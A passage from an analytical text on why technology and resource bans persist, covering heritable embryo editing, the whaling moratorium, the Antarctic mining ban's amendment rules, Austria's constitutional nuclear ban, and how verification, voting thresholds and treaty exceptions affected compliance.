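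The punishment seems to have worked as a deterrent, since nobody has credibly reported another edited child. In 2019 the Russian biologist Denis Rebrikov said he wanted to edit embryos to prevent inherited deafness, but he did not implant any. Even so, the taboo is weaker than the one against cloning. In 2017 a committee of the US national academies concluded that trials of heritable editing might be acceptable one day, for serious diseases and under strict oversight. By then many leading scientists opposed heritable editing only for the time being, and such opposition loses its force once someone makes a good case that the method is safe.

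Embryo editing has attracted investors. In 2025 at least three American companies, Manhattan Genomics, Preventive and Bootstrap Bio, were openly pursuing it. Preventive announced that it had raised about $30 million and said it would not use the method on patients unless research showed it to be safe. In November, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that the company had looked into working in the United Arab Emirates. Since 2015, Congress has used the annual spending law to stop the FDA from considering trials. In May 2025, three professional and industry bodies for cell and gene therapy called for a ten-year international moratorium, which suggests that scientists no longer regard the matter as closed.

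Part of the difference from cloning is in V, the forgone value. Editing might prevent a disease, whereas cloning only offers another way to have a child. V is small for now because couples who carry a genetic disease can usually test their IVF embryos and implant a healthy one. It would be much larger if editing could lower the risk of common illnesses such as heart disease, as some supporters hope.

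### Whales as kin and whales as food

The norm against killing whales spread quickly in the 1970s. Until then, conservationists had mainly argued that whalers were killing too many. Campaigners now added that whales were intelligent and sociable and that killing them was wrong in itself. Roger Payne's 1970 recording of humpback songs sold widely, and from 1975 Greenpeace filmed its activists steering small boats between whales and Soviet harpoons.

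Australia went from hunting whales to opposing the practice. Its last whaling station closed in November 1978. A government inquiry then recommended opposing all whaling, partly because of what scientists had learned about whales' brains and behaviour, and the government adopted that policy in 1979. The station's owners had decided to close before the inquiry reported because the market for sperm whale oil was collapsing, and almost nobody in Australia still earned a living from whaling when the government accepted the moral argument.

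The same argument sounded foreign in Japan and Norway. *Why Japan Supports Whaling* (Hirata 2005) gives cultural and political reasons. Many Japanese regarded whales as a kind of fish, and the written character for "whale" contains the one for "fish". They took foreign criticism as an attack on their food by people who ate cattle and pigs. Fisheries officials also controlled policy, and Japanese groups opposed to whaling were small and had little access to those officials. Norwegians defended the minke hunt as the sustainable use of a plentiful animal by coastal communities. Their government resumed commercial whaling in 1993 despite boycotts of Norwegian goods and the threat of American sanctions.

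Bailey (2008), in *Arrested Development*, classes the campaign against whaling as a failed attempt to change a norm, because it won a ban without persuading the states that still wanted to hunt. In Finnemore and Sikkink's terms, the norm spread among governments, but the countries where it would have made the most difference never internalised it. "Failed" may be too strong, since most former whaling nations now oppose the hunt on principle, but it does describe the campaign's effect on the states that kept whaling.

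Foreign pressure may even have backfired. A Japanese politician who gave up whaling would have seemed to be surrendering to outsiders, so condemnation abroad made it politically harder to comply. This helps explain why Japan left the whaling convention even though demand for whale meat was weak.

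## Rules that make a ban hard to lift

The campaign against whaling never persuaded Japan or Norway, but the moratorium did not depend on their consent. Once it was in the whaling convention's Schedule, removing it required three quarters of the votes cast, and the whaling states have never had that many. This kind of rule makes collective repeal harder, but it cannot stop a state from breaking the ban or leaving the treaty.

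### Veto players

A veto player is a person, party or state that must agree before a policy can change. The political scientist George Tsebelis built a general theory on this idea in the 1990s. He argued that policy is harder to change when there are more veto players and when their wishes are further apart.

Suppose 100 states vote on how much whaling to allow. State 1 wants the strictest rule, state 100 wants the loosest, and the others fall in order between them. Each votes for the option closer to its own preference. The present rule is the one state 40 likes best. A proposal to loosen it slightly gets 60 votes, from states 41 to 100, which is enough under simple majority but not if a change requires three quarters of the votes. A proposal to tighten it slightly gets 39 votes and fails either way.

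Suppose 100 states are numbered in order of the rule they prefer. With a three-quarters threshold, 75 of them must want to move the rule in the same direction, so no proposal can pass if the present rule lies anywhere from state 26's preference to state 75's. Under simple majority, only the rules preferred by states 50 and 51 are protected from change. Under unanimity, any state can block a change, so all 100 preferred rules are protected.

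A high threshold for changing a rule protects whatever is already in force, whether that is a ban or unrestricted hunting, so it helps supporters of a ban only once the ban is in place.

### Article 25 of the Madrid Protocol

There are two routes to lifting the Antarctic mining ban, one open now and another that opens in 2048. Both are set out in Article 25 of the Protocol, which the Biodiversity Center of Japan's *The Antarctic Treaty* reproduces in full.

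For an amendment to take effect now, all the Consultative Parties must agree to it and then ratify it, a procedure taken from Article XII of the Antarctic Treaty. If each of the 29 had a 90 per cent chance of agreeing, independently of the others, the chance of unanimity would be 0.9²⁹, or about 5 per cent. Governments bargain and copy one another, so their decisions are not independent, but the example shows how easily one reluctant state can block an amendment. Amendment by unanimity will remain possible after 2048.

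The other route is a review conference. From 14 January 2048, fifty years after the Protocol entered into force, any Consultative Party may request one, and the parties must then hold it as soon as practicable. An amendment needs a majority of the parties attending, including three quarters of the 26 states that were Consultative Parties when the Protocol was adopted in 1991. At least 20 of those states must therefore vote in favour, and seven can block it. The preamble of the *1991 Protocol on Environmental Protection to the Antarctic Treaty* (Centre for International Law, 1991) defines "the Parties" as the states party to the Protocol, so members without a vote at the yearly meetings also count towards the overall majority.

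An adopted amendment takes effect only when three quarters of the Consultative Parties have ratified it, including all 26 that held that status in 1991. There are now 29 Consultative Parties, and three quarters of them is 22, fewer than the 26 that must ratify anyway. The three-quarters rule will not require more ratifications until there are at least 35 Consultative Parties. The review route therefore removes the veto of only three states, Bulgaria, Ukraine and Czechia, which gained their votes after 1991. Each of the other 26 can still block an amendment by refusing to ratify it.

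Lifting the mining ban also requires a binding legal regime to be in force, with an agreed way to decide whether mining is acceptable and, if so, on what terms. The regime must safeguard the interests of both the states that claim territory in Antarctica and those that reject the claims. A review conference cannot simply delete Article 7, because any proposal to change it must include such a regime. Governments would have to negotiate another agreement like the 1988 minerals convention, which took six years to negotiate and which no state ratified.

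The last paragraph of Article 25 weakens these rules. If an amendment to the mining ban has not taken effect within three years of its adoption, any party may give notice and leave the Protocol two years later. For example, if a conference adopted an amendment in 2048 and it had not taken effect by 2051, parties could then give notice and be free of the ban in 2053. The United States insisted on an exit during the negotiations in 1991.

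No state can use this exit alone, because a conference must first adopt an amendment with the support of at least 20 of the original 26 states. But the exit does weaken a single state's veto. Suppose 25 of the 26 want regulated mining and one refuses to ratify. Before 2048 that refusal keeps the ban in place, but afterwards the others can threaten to leave. The holdout then has to choose between mining under agreed rules and mining by states that the Protocol no longer binds.

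### What happens in 2048

The Antarctic mining ban may be reviewed in 2048, but it does not expire then. Nothing happens that January unless a Consultative Party asks for a conference, and if the conference fails to agree, the ban continues. ASOC's *The Antarctic Treaty* (2024), a post by a coalition of conservation groups, attributes the common belief in a 2048 expiry to the fifty-year review clause and to a fear that greed will lead countries to mine once they can.

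Choquet (2018), in *Interdiction de l'exploitation minière en Antarctique, une réalité menacée ?*, gives this misunderstanding among the public and media as one reason the treaty states reaffirmed the ban in 2016. The states warned against the expiry myth again in a declaration at their 2023 meeting in Helsinki. The correction is worth repeating because a government that believed in an expiry date would have a reason to start preparing for it.

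Daily Maverick's *45th Antarctic Treaty Consultative Meeting* objects that the diplomats who celebrate the mining ban leave out its weak points, and that the ban is not immune to pressure. The objection is fair, because the review conference would give supporters of mining a formal occasion to argue their case and the exit would give them something to bargain with, neither of which they have today.

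### Three quarters of the votes on whaling

A change to the Schedule needs the support of three quarters of the members voting, and abstentions do not count. A proposal therefore needs at least three votes in favor for every vote against. If all 89 members voted, 23 could block any change.

The moratorium itself barely met this test in 1982. It needed 24 of the 32 votes and passed 25 to 7, so it would have failed if two supporters had voted against it.

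In 2006 the commission voted 33 to 32, with one abstention, to adopt a declaration proposed by Japan that the moratorium was no longer necessary (Bowman, 2008, *"Normalizing" the International Convention for the Regulation of Whaling*). The declaration passed because it was a resolution, which needs only a simple majority but does not bind anyone. Changing the catch limits would have required three quarters of the 65 votes, or 49. Japan's side was 16 short, and the moratorium stayed in place.

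Bowman notes that by the 2007 meeting, changes in membership had shifted the balance back towards the moratorium. Under a simple-majority rule, the commission might so have lifted the ban one year and restored it the next. But some of the 33 governments may have voted for the declaration only because it changed nothing. The meeting that passed it also defeated Japanese proposals to let coastal communities take 150 minke whales a year and to abolish the whale sanctuary in the Southern Ocean, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 23–27 September 2024* (2024).

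Japan tried to change the three-quarters threshold in 2018, at the commission's meeting in Florianópolis, Brazil. Its package would have set commercial catch limits for some species and created a committee on sustainable whaling. It also called for a diplomatic conference to amend the convention so that a simple majority could alter quotas. A conference was necessary because the three-quarters rule is in the convention, not the Schedule, so the commission cannot change it by a vote.

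The package lost by 27 votes to 41, with Russia and South Korea abstaining, according to the Animal Welfare Institute's *2018 IWC 67 Meeting in Florianopolis, Brazil* (2018), a daily account by a group that opposes whaling. It needed 51 of the 68 votes, but it would also have failed under the simple majority that Japan wanted, so the threshold did not decide the result.

In Gazeta's *Proposta que abria espaço pra liberação da caça de baleias é barrada*, Fábia Luna, who coordinated a Brazilian government centre for research on aquatic mammals, argued that with a lower voting threshold Japan could have brought more friendly countries to the following meeting and ended the moratorium there. On this view, the higher threshold protects the moratorium even when the whaling side is in the minority, because it makes recruiting a few more members not worth the trouble. This is plausible but hard to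 check, since nobody keeps a record of the proposals that governments decided not to make.

India wanted to keep the moratorium but supported Japan on the voting rule. Its delegate pointed out that a simple-majority rule would have let the commission create a new whale sanctuary in a vote two days earlier.

### How the threshold blocks new protection

The sanctuary would cover the South Atlantic from West Africa to the coasts of Argentina, Uruguay and Brazil. Brazil first proposed it in 1998. Creating it requires a change to the Schedule. A clear majority has supported the proposal in recent votes, but it has never passed. The table compares it with other votes.

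| Vote | For | Against | Needed to change the Schedule | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moratorium, 1982 | 25 | 7 | 24 | 1 to spare |
| Declaration against the moratorium, 2006 | 33 | 32 | 49 | 16 short |
| South Atlantic sanctuary, 2016 | 38 | 24 | 47 | 9 short |
| South Atlantic sanctuary, 2018 | 39 | 25 | 48 | 9 short |
| Indigenous subsistence quotas, 2018 | 58 | 7 | 49 | 9 to spare |
| Japan's package, 2018 | 27 | 41 | 51 | 24 short |
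| South Atlantic sanctuary, 2024 | 40 | 14 | 41 | 1 short |

In 2022 the commission did not vote on the sanctuary because it lacked a quorum. Two years later the proposal failed 40 to 14, short by "one or two votes" in the words of Humane Society International's *Bitter disappointment as pro-whaling nations at IWC block South Atlantic whale sanctuary*. It would have passed 41 to 13 if one opponent had changed sides. If no opponent had, it would have needed two more votes in favour, because 14 votes against require 42 in favour.

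The sanctuary proposal would also have passed in 2024 if one opponent had been absent, so attendance matters. Only 57 governments had voting rights by the day of that vote, and several delegates from developing countries had trouble getting visas. At the Hobart meeting in October 2026, the proposal fell four votes short, dpa reported. Finland and Luxembourg, both supporters, were absent, but their two votes would not have been enough.

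The moratorium's defenders might not have enough votes to adopt it today, because a change to the Schedule requires three quarters of the votes cast. In 2018 they passed a declaration reaffirming the moratorium by 40 votes to 27, but a Schedule change would have required 51. In 2024 a resolution supporting it passed by 37 to 12, exactly the number a Schedule change would have required. The resolution did not need a three-quarters majority, and low attendance helped it reach one.

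Members can still change the Schedule when few of them object, as the vote on subsistence quotas shows. Those quotas also show why the default matters when members cannot agree. They used to expire after a few years, so a blocking minority could end a legal hunt by refusing to renew them. Opponents blocked renewal of the American quota in 2002. The 2018 amendment provided for automatic renewal, and in 2024 the commission extended the quotas without a debate.

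The moratorium was helped by a lucky choice of wording. Paragraph 10(e) committed members to review the zero catch limits by 1990 but set no date for the limits to expire. If they had expired in 1990 unless renewed by a three-quarters majority, the whaling states could have ended the moratorium with just over a quarter of the votes, the same share that now blocks them from lifting it.

Rules that require consensus produce the same problem in the seas around Antarctica. The need for general agreement keeps miners out of Antarctica, but it also lets krill boats keep fishing in its waters. A separate commission of 27 members manages fishing there. In 2009 it committed to a network of marine protected areas, but it has created only two. Its 2026 meeting again ended without agreement on any of the new proposals, according to *Antarctic Commission Ends Hobart Meeting Without New Marine Protected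 Areas*, a statement by conservation groups reprinted in The Ritz Herald.

### Austria's constitutional act

Countries can also protect a ban from repeal by an ordinary majority. Austria did this in 1999 with a five-paragraph constitutional law, published in English by the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency as *Federal Constitutional Act for a Nonnuclear Austria* (1999). The law forbids building nuclear fission power plants or starting up existing ones, which covers the unused reactor at Zwentendorf. It also bans nuclear weapons from Austrian territory and restricts the transport of fissile material.

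The act has no amendment procedure of its own, so the general rule for Austrian constitutional law applies. Repeal needs two thirds of the votes in the National Council, the lower house, with at least half the members present. If all 183 members vote, 122 must be in favour and 62 can block. A third of the members of either house can also force a referendum on the repeal.

None of the other nuclear exits had this protection. Belgium's ban was an ordinary law, Denmark's was a parliamentary decision on energy planning, and Italy needed only an ordinary law to begin its return to nuclear power. Switzerland's ban is also in an ordinary law, but citizens can demand a referendum on its repeal, as they have now done, so voters can also block the repeal.

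Belgium has repealed its ban, Italy and Denmark have moved towards nuclear power, and the Swiss parliament has voted to do so, while Austria has not. This is weaker evidence that Austria's constitutional protection works than it seems, because the Belgian repeal passed by 102 votes to 8 and would have met a two-thirds rule. The Italian law got about 64 per cent of the votes for or against in the Chamber of Deputies, so it would have narrowly failed under that rule if everyone had voted the same way.

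Plentiful hydropower and agreement among its main parties also give Austria reasons to keep its ban that are unrelated to its constitution. The two-thirds rule would matter only if a majority of parliament wanted reactors but fell short of two thirds, which has not happened since 1999.

Public opinion probably also helps explain why entrenched bans last. A constitutional act needs two thirds of the votes to pass, so only a ban with very broad support can get this protection, and such a ban would probably have lasted for some time anyway. Austria's ban survived for 21 years as an ordinary law before it became constitutional, and Denmark has gone without nuclear power for 41 years with no entrenchment.

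### The case against entrenchment

The oldest objection to such rules is democratic. In 1789 Thomas Jefferson wrote to James Madison that one generation has no right to bind the next, and proposed that every constitution and law lapse after 19 years. Hardly any Austrian now under 67 was old enough to vote in the close referendum of 1978, and younger Austrians who disagree with the result need two thirds of parliament to change it. Two thirds of an elected parliament confirmed the ban in 1999, which partly answers the objection, but that vote is also getting older.

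If a review conference held after 2048 adopts a change to the Antarctic mining ban, each of the 26 states that were Consultative Parties in 1991 can block it by refusing to ratify. A country that becomes a Consultative Party in 2030 will be bound by the ban but will not have this veto.

Supporters can reply that the two possible mistakes are not equally bad. If a ban on mining turns out to be unnecessary, a later generation can lift it and the ore will still be there. An oil spill under the ice or the extinction of a whale species might be impossible to undo. This is a good reason to make some bans harder to lift than to adopt. It is less convincing for nuclear power, where a ban also does lasting harm if fossil fuels replace the reactors, because the added carbon dioxide stays in the air for centuries.

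A high threshold can also preserve errors, as it did in the whaling commission. Bowman writes that in the commission's early decades, the whaling nations chronically failed to accept effective limits on their catches. The three-quarters rule helped to protect excessive hunting until the moratorium, which came only after an influx of members with no stake in whaling during the 1970s. Anyone who considers the moratorium outdated can likewise object that the rule now protects the ban, since the commission accepted a method for setting safe quotas in 1994 but has never used it to allow a commercial hunt.

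The most practical objection is that members who cannot win inside an organisation may leave it. On the day Japan's package failed, its vice-minister for fisheries, Masaaki Taniai, threatened "a fundamental reassessment of its position as a member" (Barnett 2018, *Japan's commercial whaling bid rejected by IWC*). Japan left the following year. Russia had abstained because it feared the vote would split the commission. At the same meeting, Antigua and Barbuda called for a new organisation to manage whales.

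The three-quarters threshold alone probably does not explain Japan's departure, because Japan lost by 14 votes and would have lost under a simple majority too. But under a simple majority it would have needed to win over only eight opponents, and might have stayed to try. The three-quarters rule meant it needed 24, which left it little reason to wait for the next meeting.

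## How much verification the bans had

A high voting threshold stops members from lifting a ban, but they still need verification, meaning inspection, monitoring or any other way of finding out whether the others are complying. In the inequality, verification raises p, the chance of detection. But p can be high without inspectors, because some activities are too big to hide and because rivals, journalists and campaigners watch for their own reasons. On the Soviet whaling fleets, p was low even though inspectors were aboard.

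### Inspections in Antarctica

Under Article VII of the 1959 Antarctic Treaty, each Consultative Party may appoint observers who can go anywhere in Antarctica at any time, without warning. They may enter every station, examine all equipment, board ships and aircraft at loading and unloading points, and observe from the air. Governments must tell one another in advance about their expeditions, stations and military personnel.

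The Antarctic Treaty's negotiators were worried about weapons rather than mining. According to CSIS's *Antarctic Monitoring Tools in Action*, the chief American negotiator also hoped the inspections would provide practical experience for later arms control treaties with the Soviet Union. Article 14 of the Madrid Protocol later extended inspection to the environmental rules, which include the mining ban. The inspected country may comment on the inspection report, and the treaty states then discuss it at their next meeting and make it public.

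New Zealand carried out the first inspection under the Antarctic Treaty in 1963, at two American stations. CSIS counts 60 inspections by February 2020, or about one a year. In early 2020, four Australians visited six stations belonging to five countries. They had full access everywhere and found no breach of the treaty, according to the Australian Antarctic Program's *Australian Antarctic Treaty Inspections 2020* (2020). Their main concern was Russia's Molodezhnaya station, where they found decaying buildings, contamination and waste. Nobody had inspected it on the ground since 1983.

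An American team visited South Korean, Italian and Chinese stations that season with about 36 hours' notice. It found no weapons and urged China to submit the final environmental evaluation for its new station, which China did in October 2021. In January 2026 American officials spent five days inspecting Australian, Chinese, Indian and Russian stations in the Larsemann Hills, on the coast of East Antarctica. *The United States Staying the Course in Antarctica* (Muntean 2026) reports that the State Department named mining among the prohibited activities it was checking for. The other treaty states welcomed the inspection report that May, according to Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs.

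Inspectors in Antarctica have left many facilities unvisited. The Antarctic Treaty Consultative Meeting's *Report of the Intersessional Contact Group on Inspections in Antarctica* (2017) lists more than thirty that nobody had inspected since 1998. Most were small or seasonal, but one was Progress, Russia's year-round station in the Larsemann Hills. A joint American and Russian team inspected the Chinese and Indian stations in the same area in 2012, but not Progress. Inspectors' recommendations are not binding, and the treaty meeting had never used its power to appoint its own inspectors.

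The right to inspect Antarctic stations is of little use to a state that cannot reach them, as the Modern War Institute points out. Even the Australian inspectors in 2020 needed an American flight, Italian helicopters and beds at Molodezhnaya, one of the stations they were inspecting. Bad weather kept them there for over a week. The advance notice system works even less well. By 2023 only 10 of the 29 Consultative Parties had filed a report in each of the previous ten years, and China had filed none between 2017 and 2022.

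These gaps matter little for the mining ban, because a mine would be hard to miss. Commercial satellites could photograph an oil field's platforms and tankers. According to the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, station inspections reassure governments that others are not breaking the treaty's rules to gain an advantage. This reassurance may well have helped hold the treaty together, but nobody can say how the mining ban would have fared without it.

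### The Russian seismic surveys

Prospecting is much harder to judge than mining. A seismic survey ship releases bursts of compressed air and records the echoes from layers of rock under the seabed. Geologists can use these echoes to work out how the ice sheet grew or how Antarctica separated from neighbouring continents, and an oil company can use them to find thick sediments and the structures that trap oil. Because the ban exempts scientific research, a survey's legality depends on its purpose, which an inspector could not determine from the equipment on board.

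The Russian surveys use the *Akademik Alexander Karpinsky*, a ship owned by the state company Rosgeologia. Russia and South Africa, where the ship docks, both say the exemption covers its work, according to Daily Maverick's *Antarctica Day 2024* (2024). The Democratic Alliance, a party in South Africa's governing coalition, says the surveys are a breach because they are exploration meant to lead to exploitation. The United States has sanctioned the ship to hold back future energy and mining projects. The treaty meeting decides by consensus, so Russia could block any finding against itself.

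Rosgeologia's surveys became public without an inspection. The company announced its results, journalists followed the ship on a public tracking website, and protesters met it in Cape Town in January and April 2023. Inspectors might not have had the right to board the ship, because Article VII of the Antarctic Treaty covers ships only where they load or unload in Antarctica.

A better test of purpose is whether surveyors share their data. Antarctic scientists have run a shared library of seismic data since 1991. Those who collect data should deposit them within four years, and the data become open to everyone within eight. A company that planned to drill would have a reason to withhold its best results. Rosgeologia could deposit its data and still use them to look for oil, so sharing would not prove that its surveys were purely scientific, but missing surveys would be evidence of prospecting.

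Outsiders can check little of what happens in the treaty meetings. Daily Maverick (2025), which has followed the meetings since 2021, reports that the host country tends to open only one of about six agenda items to the public, and that this item is mostly ceremonial. Even when reporters can track a survey ship across the Southern Ocean, they cannot hear what governments say to one another about it.

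### What the Soviet whalers hid

The whaling convention set limits on species, sizes and numbers long before the moratorium, but for decades it left each government to inspect its own fleet. Ivashchenko, Clapham and Brownell report in *Soviet Illegal Whaling* that Soviet inspectors mostly helped their fleets meet the state's production targets and ignored illegal catches. Over forty years the Soviet Union reported killing 185,778 whales in the Antarctic but actually killed at least 338,336, leaving about 45 per cent of the catch unreported. Ivashchenko and colleagues estimate that Soviet fleets killed about 180,000 whales illegally worldwide.

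Humpbacks were among the whales worst affected by unreported Soviet whaling. The Soviet Union reported killing 2,710 in the Southern Hemisphere but killed 48,721, according to Clapham and Ivashchenko (2012). More than half of them died in two seasons, from 1959 to 1961. Captains disguised ships and tampered with scientific data, according to Pacific Standard's *The Most Senseless Environmental Crime of the 20th Century*.

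In 1972 the whaling commission began putting an international observer on every fleet. The Soviet fleets still illegally killed at least 17 blue whales in the first year. A factory ship worked with 15 to 25 smaller catcher boats. When one of them killed a protected whale, it radioed ahead so that the factory ship's crew could distract the observer. The crew needed about half an hour to cut up the carcass, according to Hakai Magazine's *Industrial Whaling of the 20th Century Was Worse Than We Thought*. Soviet and Japanese whalers also observed each other's fleets, which weakened the checks because each side had something to lose from being strict.

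The observers may have prevented some illegal killing, but it is hard to know how much. By 1972 there were few humpbacks left to kill, so the illegal catch would probably have fallen even without the observers.

Some scientists at the commission suspected unreported killing, but none of them guessed its scale. The biologist Alexei Yablokov, an adviser to President Boris Yeltsin, made it public only in 1993, after the Soviet Union had collapsed and there was no Soviet government left to punish. Other biologists had secretly kept the real records, which made it possible to correct most of the Antarctic figures, according to *Illegal Soviet Whaling* (2016). *Too much is never enough* (Ivashchenko and Clapham, 2014) also drew on secret industry reports and interviews with former whalers.

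### Meat markets and the supervision scheme

After the moratorium, geneticists found a way to check on whaling without boarding a ship. In 1993 Scott Baker and Stephen Palumbi bought whale meat in Japanese shops and copied its DNA in a hotel room, because wildlife trade rules stopped them from taking the meat home. Most of it should have been minke whale, which Japan was hunting under research permits, but they also found fin and humpback whale. Some of the meat could have been old frozen stock or legal imports, so the findings did not prove that anyone had broken the rules.

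Later surveys estimated the number of whales on the market as well as their species. Suppose one survey finds meat from 50 different whales, a second also finds 50, and 5 whales turn up in both. The second survey found a tenth of the whales from the first, which suggests that about 500 whales are on the market. Baker and colleagues (2007) applied a more elaborate version of this method in South Korea, where shops could legally sell only whales that had died by accident in fishing nets. From purchases made between 1999 and 2003, they estimated that 827 minke whales had passed through the markets, compared with an official figure of 458. Either fishermen were not reporting many accidents or some of the deaths were not accidents.

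Such surveys occasionally led to penalties. In 2009 activists with hidden cameras ordered whale at a sushi restaurant in Santa Monica, California, and Baker's laboratory identified it as sei whale, an endangered species. Federal prosecutors brought charges in March 2010, and the restaurant closed the same month. The prosecutors used American wildlife law, not the whaling convention, which leaves punishment to each government.

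The whaling commission had made a supervision scheme a condition of renewed hunting, and governments might have built these methods into it. Drafts of the scheme included international observers on board, satellite tracking of vessels, and DNA registers that would let inspectors match meat in a shop to a legally caught whale. Norway and Japan already kept registers but wanted to keep control of them. The talks also stalled over whether the scheme should restrict research permits and whether agreeing on it would end the moratorium, and by 2006 they were deadlocked.

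Neither side had much reason to compromise. Norway was already hunting under its objection, and an agreement would have brought it costs and foreign observers. Opponents of whaling would have lost one of the last official obstacles to commercial quotas. The Soviet revelations came just as the commission was settling on a method for setting safe quotas, and they gave opponents a strong reason to insist on strict supervision. The lack of verification therefore helped sustain the whaling ban, because commercial hunting could not lawfully resume under the commission's own conditions while nobody could guarantee that whalers would hunt honestly.

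### Clinics and reactors

No inspectorate looks for cloned children. Regulators such as Britain's inspect licensed fertility clinics, but someone planning to clone a child would be very unlikely to apply for a licence. After the birth, a DNA test could show whether the child was a clone, if the family agreed to one. A clone's nuclear DNA would match that of someone born years earlier, as if the two were identical twins. But nobody would have grounds to ask for a test unless someone revealed the cloning.

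Someone involved in a secret cloning project might well reveal it. At the success rate of the 2019 macaque experiment, one birth would take about 13 surrogate mothers, and perhaps a dozen staff would also know. If each of these 25 people independently had a 5 per cent chance of revealing the secret, the chance that nobody did would be 0.95²⁵, or about 28 per cent. The chance that five such projects would all stay secret is about 0.2 per cent. The numbers are invented, but they suggest that one clone could quite possibly be kept hidden but an industry could not.

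Several American scientists knew about He Jiankui's gene-editing work before the twins were born and did not make it public. It became known only when a reporter found his trial documents in an online register and he announced the births himself. He Jiankui wanted the credit, but a family that had privately paid for a clone would not, so the lack of confirmed human clones is better evidence that no fame-seeking scientist has made one than that no private customer has bought one.

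Nuclear exits hardly need verification. A power reactor takes years and thousands of workers to build, and it has to be connected to the grid to earn money. The ban is also the state's own law, not a promise to other states, so no foreign government needs to check compliance. Syria secretly built a reactor in the desert, which Israel bombed in 2007, but that reactor was apparently meant to produce plutonium for weapons, not electricity for sale.

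### Biological and chemical weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans developing, producing and stockpiling biological weapons but has no inspectors. A government that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Soviet leaders signed the convention and then expanded their weapons programme, which came to employ tens of thousands of people. Much of it operated under the cover of a civilian drug and vaccine organisation. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, which the Soviet government blamed on contaminated meat. Western governments suspected the truth but could not inspect the plant, and Russia did not admit to the programme until 1992.

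The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, requires governments to declare their stocks and plants, which an organisation in The Hague inspects. Its inspectors verified the destruction of more than 72,000 tonnes of declared chemical agents. The United States, the last declared owner, finished destroying its stock in 2023. Inspection did not stop Syria from cheating. It joined in 2013 and gave up a large stockpile, but investigators later found that its air force had gone on to use sarin and chlorine. In 2021 the other members suspended Syria's voting rights. This penalty was mild, but the Soviet Union faced none for its biological weapons.

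The comparison favours inspection, but the chemical and biological weapons treaties also differed in other ways. The chemical treaty came after the Cold War, when the two countries with the largest stocks had already agreed to destroy them. Biological weapons are also harder to inspect for, because a small plant can grow an arsenal in weeks and the same equipment makes vaccines. Governments may have agreed to inspections where they expected them to work.

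### When weak verification is enough

| Restraint | Formal inspection | Hiding a breach | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antarctic mining ban | Any Consultative Party, without notice | Nearly impossible for a mine | Obeyed |
| Whaling limits before 1972 | Each government's own inspectors | Easy at sea | Broken on a huge scale |
| Whaling limits from 1972 | International observers | Possible with a distraction | Still broken, probably less |
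| Reproductive cloning bans | None that looks for clones | Easy after the birth | No confirmed breach |
| Nuclear exits | None needed | Nearly impossible | Obeyed |
| Biological weapons | None | Easy | Secretly broken by the Soviet Union |
| Chemical weapons | Declarations and inspections | Hard for stockpiles, easier for small amounts | Mostly obeyed, broken by Syria |

Inspection alone does not explain the last column. The bans on cloning and biological weapons both lack inspection, and violations of either are easy to hide, but as far as anyone knows, only the biological weapons ban was broken on a large scale. The outcomes differed because the actors wanted biological weapons more than they wanted cloning.

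The inequality shows how these things trade off. For someone who acts in secret, p should multiply R as well as F. The actor then complies as long as V − S < p(F + R) + K, which means that the chance of detection has to satisfy

p > (V − S − K) / (F + R)

In the earlier invented example, the forgone value is €30 million, the cost of starting again €25 million, the fine €20 million and the loss of reputation €15 million. For the company to comply, the chance of detection has to be above 5/35, or about 14 per cent. If the company has kept its plant and can start again at no cost, the chance has to be above 30/35, or about 86 per cent. If starting again would cost €25 million and the forgone value is less than that, the company complies even when nobody is watching.

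Soviet whalers could easily take extra whales because their ships were already at sea legally, and the state plan rewarded them for doing so. Only a very high chance of detection would have deterred them, and for decades there was almost none. Antarctic miners, by contrast, would have to build everything from scratch to reach minerals of doubtful value. Weak verification would be enough to deter them, and their operations would be easy to see anyway.

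Soviet whaling fleets could hide illegal catches among legal ones, much as the Soviet Union hid its biological weapons programme among vaccine plants. A complete ban on whaling is easier to check, because the mere presence of a factory ship at sea is evidence of a violation.

None of the four main restraints clearly survived because of formal inspection. The strongest case for inspection is Antarctica, where it may have maintained the trust on which the treaty depends. Detection only helps if someone is prepared to act on it. Norway publishes its commercial whale catches, so detection is already certain, but the International Whaling Commission has no power to stop the hunt.

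## Exceptions, objections and withdrawals

Norway can publish its whale catches because the commercial catch limit of zero does not bind it. Most long-lived bans contain exceptions of this sort. A ban can permit some purposes, such as research, or exempt some groups, such as indigenous hunters. Some treaties let a member opt out of a new rule by objecting to it, and most let a member leave.

An exception can relieve pressure on a ban or weaken it. In the inequality, whether a restraint holds depends on the capable actor that most wants the technology, and an exception removes that actor from the comparison. But the permitted activity may grow until the ban covers very little. R may also fall for everyone else, because it is hard to condemn a country for doing what its neighbour does lawfully.

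Members of the whaling convention have used exceptions, objections and withdrawals. The totals below are sums from the International Whaling Commission's *Total catches*, which starts with the 1985/86 season.

| Carve-out | Who used it | Whales killed to 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Objection or reservation | Norway, Soviet Union, Japan, Iceland | About 29,200 |
| Research permits | Japan (95 per cent), Iceland, Norway, South Korea | About 18,600 |
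| Subsistence quotas | Greenland, Russia, United States, St. Vincent and the Grenadines | About 12,500 |
| Leaving | Japan, from July 2019 | About 1,100 |

### Objections and reservations

A government has ninety days to object to a change in the Schedule. If one does, the other members get another ninety days to object. After that, the change binds every government that did not object. An objector may withdraw its objection at any time but cannot lodge a new one later.

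Japan and the Soviet Union, exempt from the whaling moratorium because they had objected to it, together killed 4,969 minke whales in the Antarctic in each of its first two seasons. The Soviet Union then stopped. Russia has kept the objection and could lawfully hunt, but it has not resumed commercial whaling.

Norway stopped commercial whaling after the 1987 season, took small numbers under research permits, and resumed the commercial hunt in 1993. Before the moratorium, it killed about 2,000 minke whales a year, according to EIA. Rhein-Zeitung's *Walfang in Europa* (2026) reports that its largest catch since then was 736, in 2014, and that its whalers took 418 of a permitted 1,641 in 2026. Although Norway sets its own quota, the exempt hunt has stayed below two fifths of its earlier size.

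Iceland gave up its chance to object to the whaling moratorium in 1983, when its parliament decided by a single vote to accept it. It hunted whales under research permits until 1989, left the convention in 1992, and rejoined in 2002 with a reservation, a statement made on joining that a particular rule will not apply. The commission accepted the reservation by 19 votes to 18, with Iceland voting on its own case. In return, Iceland promised not to hunt commercially before 2006.

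Several governments still reject Iceland's reservation. Their complaint is reasonable, because the ninety-day limit means little if a member can leave and rejoin to get an exemption it failed to claim in time. But if the vote had failed, Iceland would have stayed outside and could have hunted without promising to wait. No other member has left and rejoined to get an exemption.

### Iceland's 2026 season

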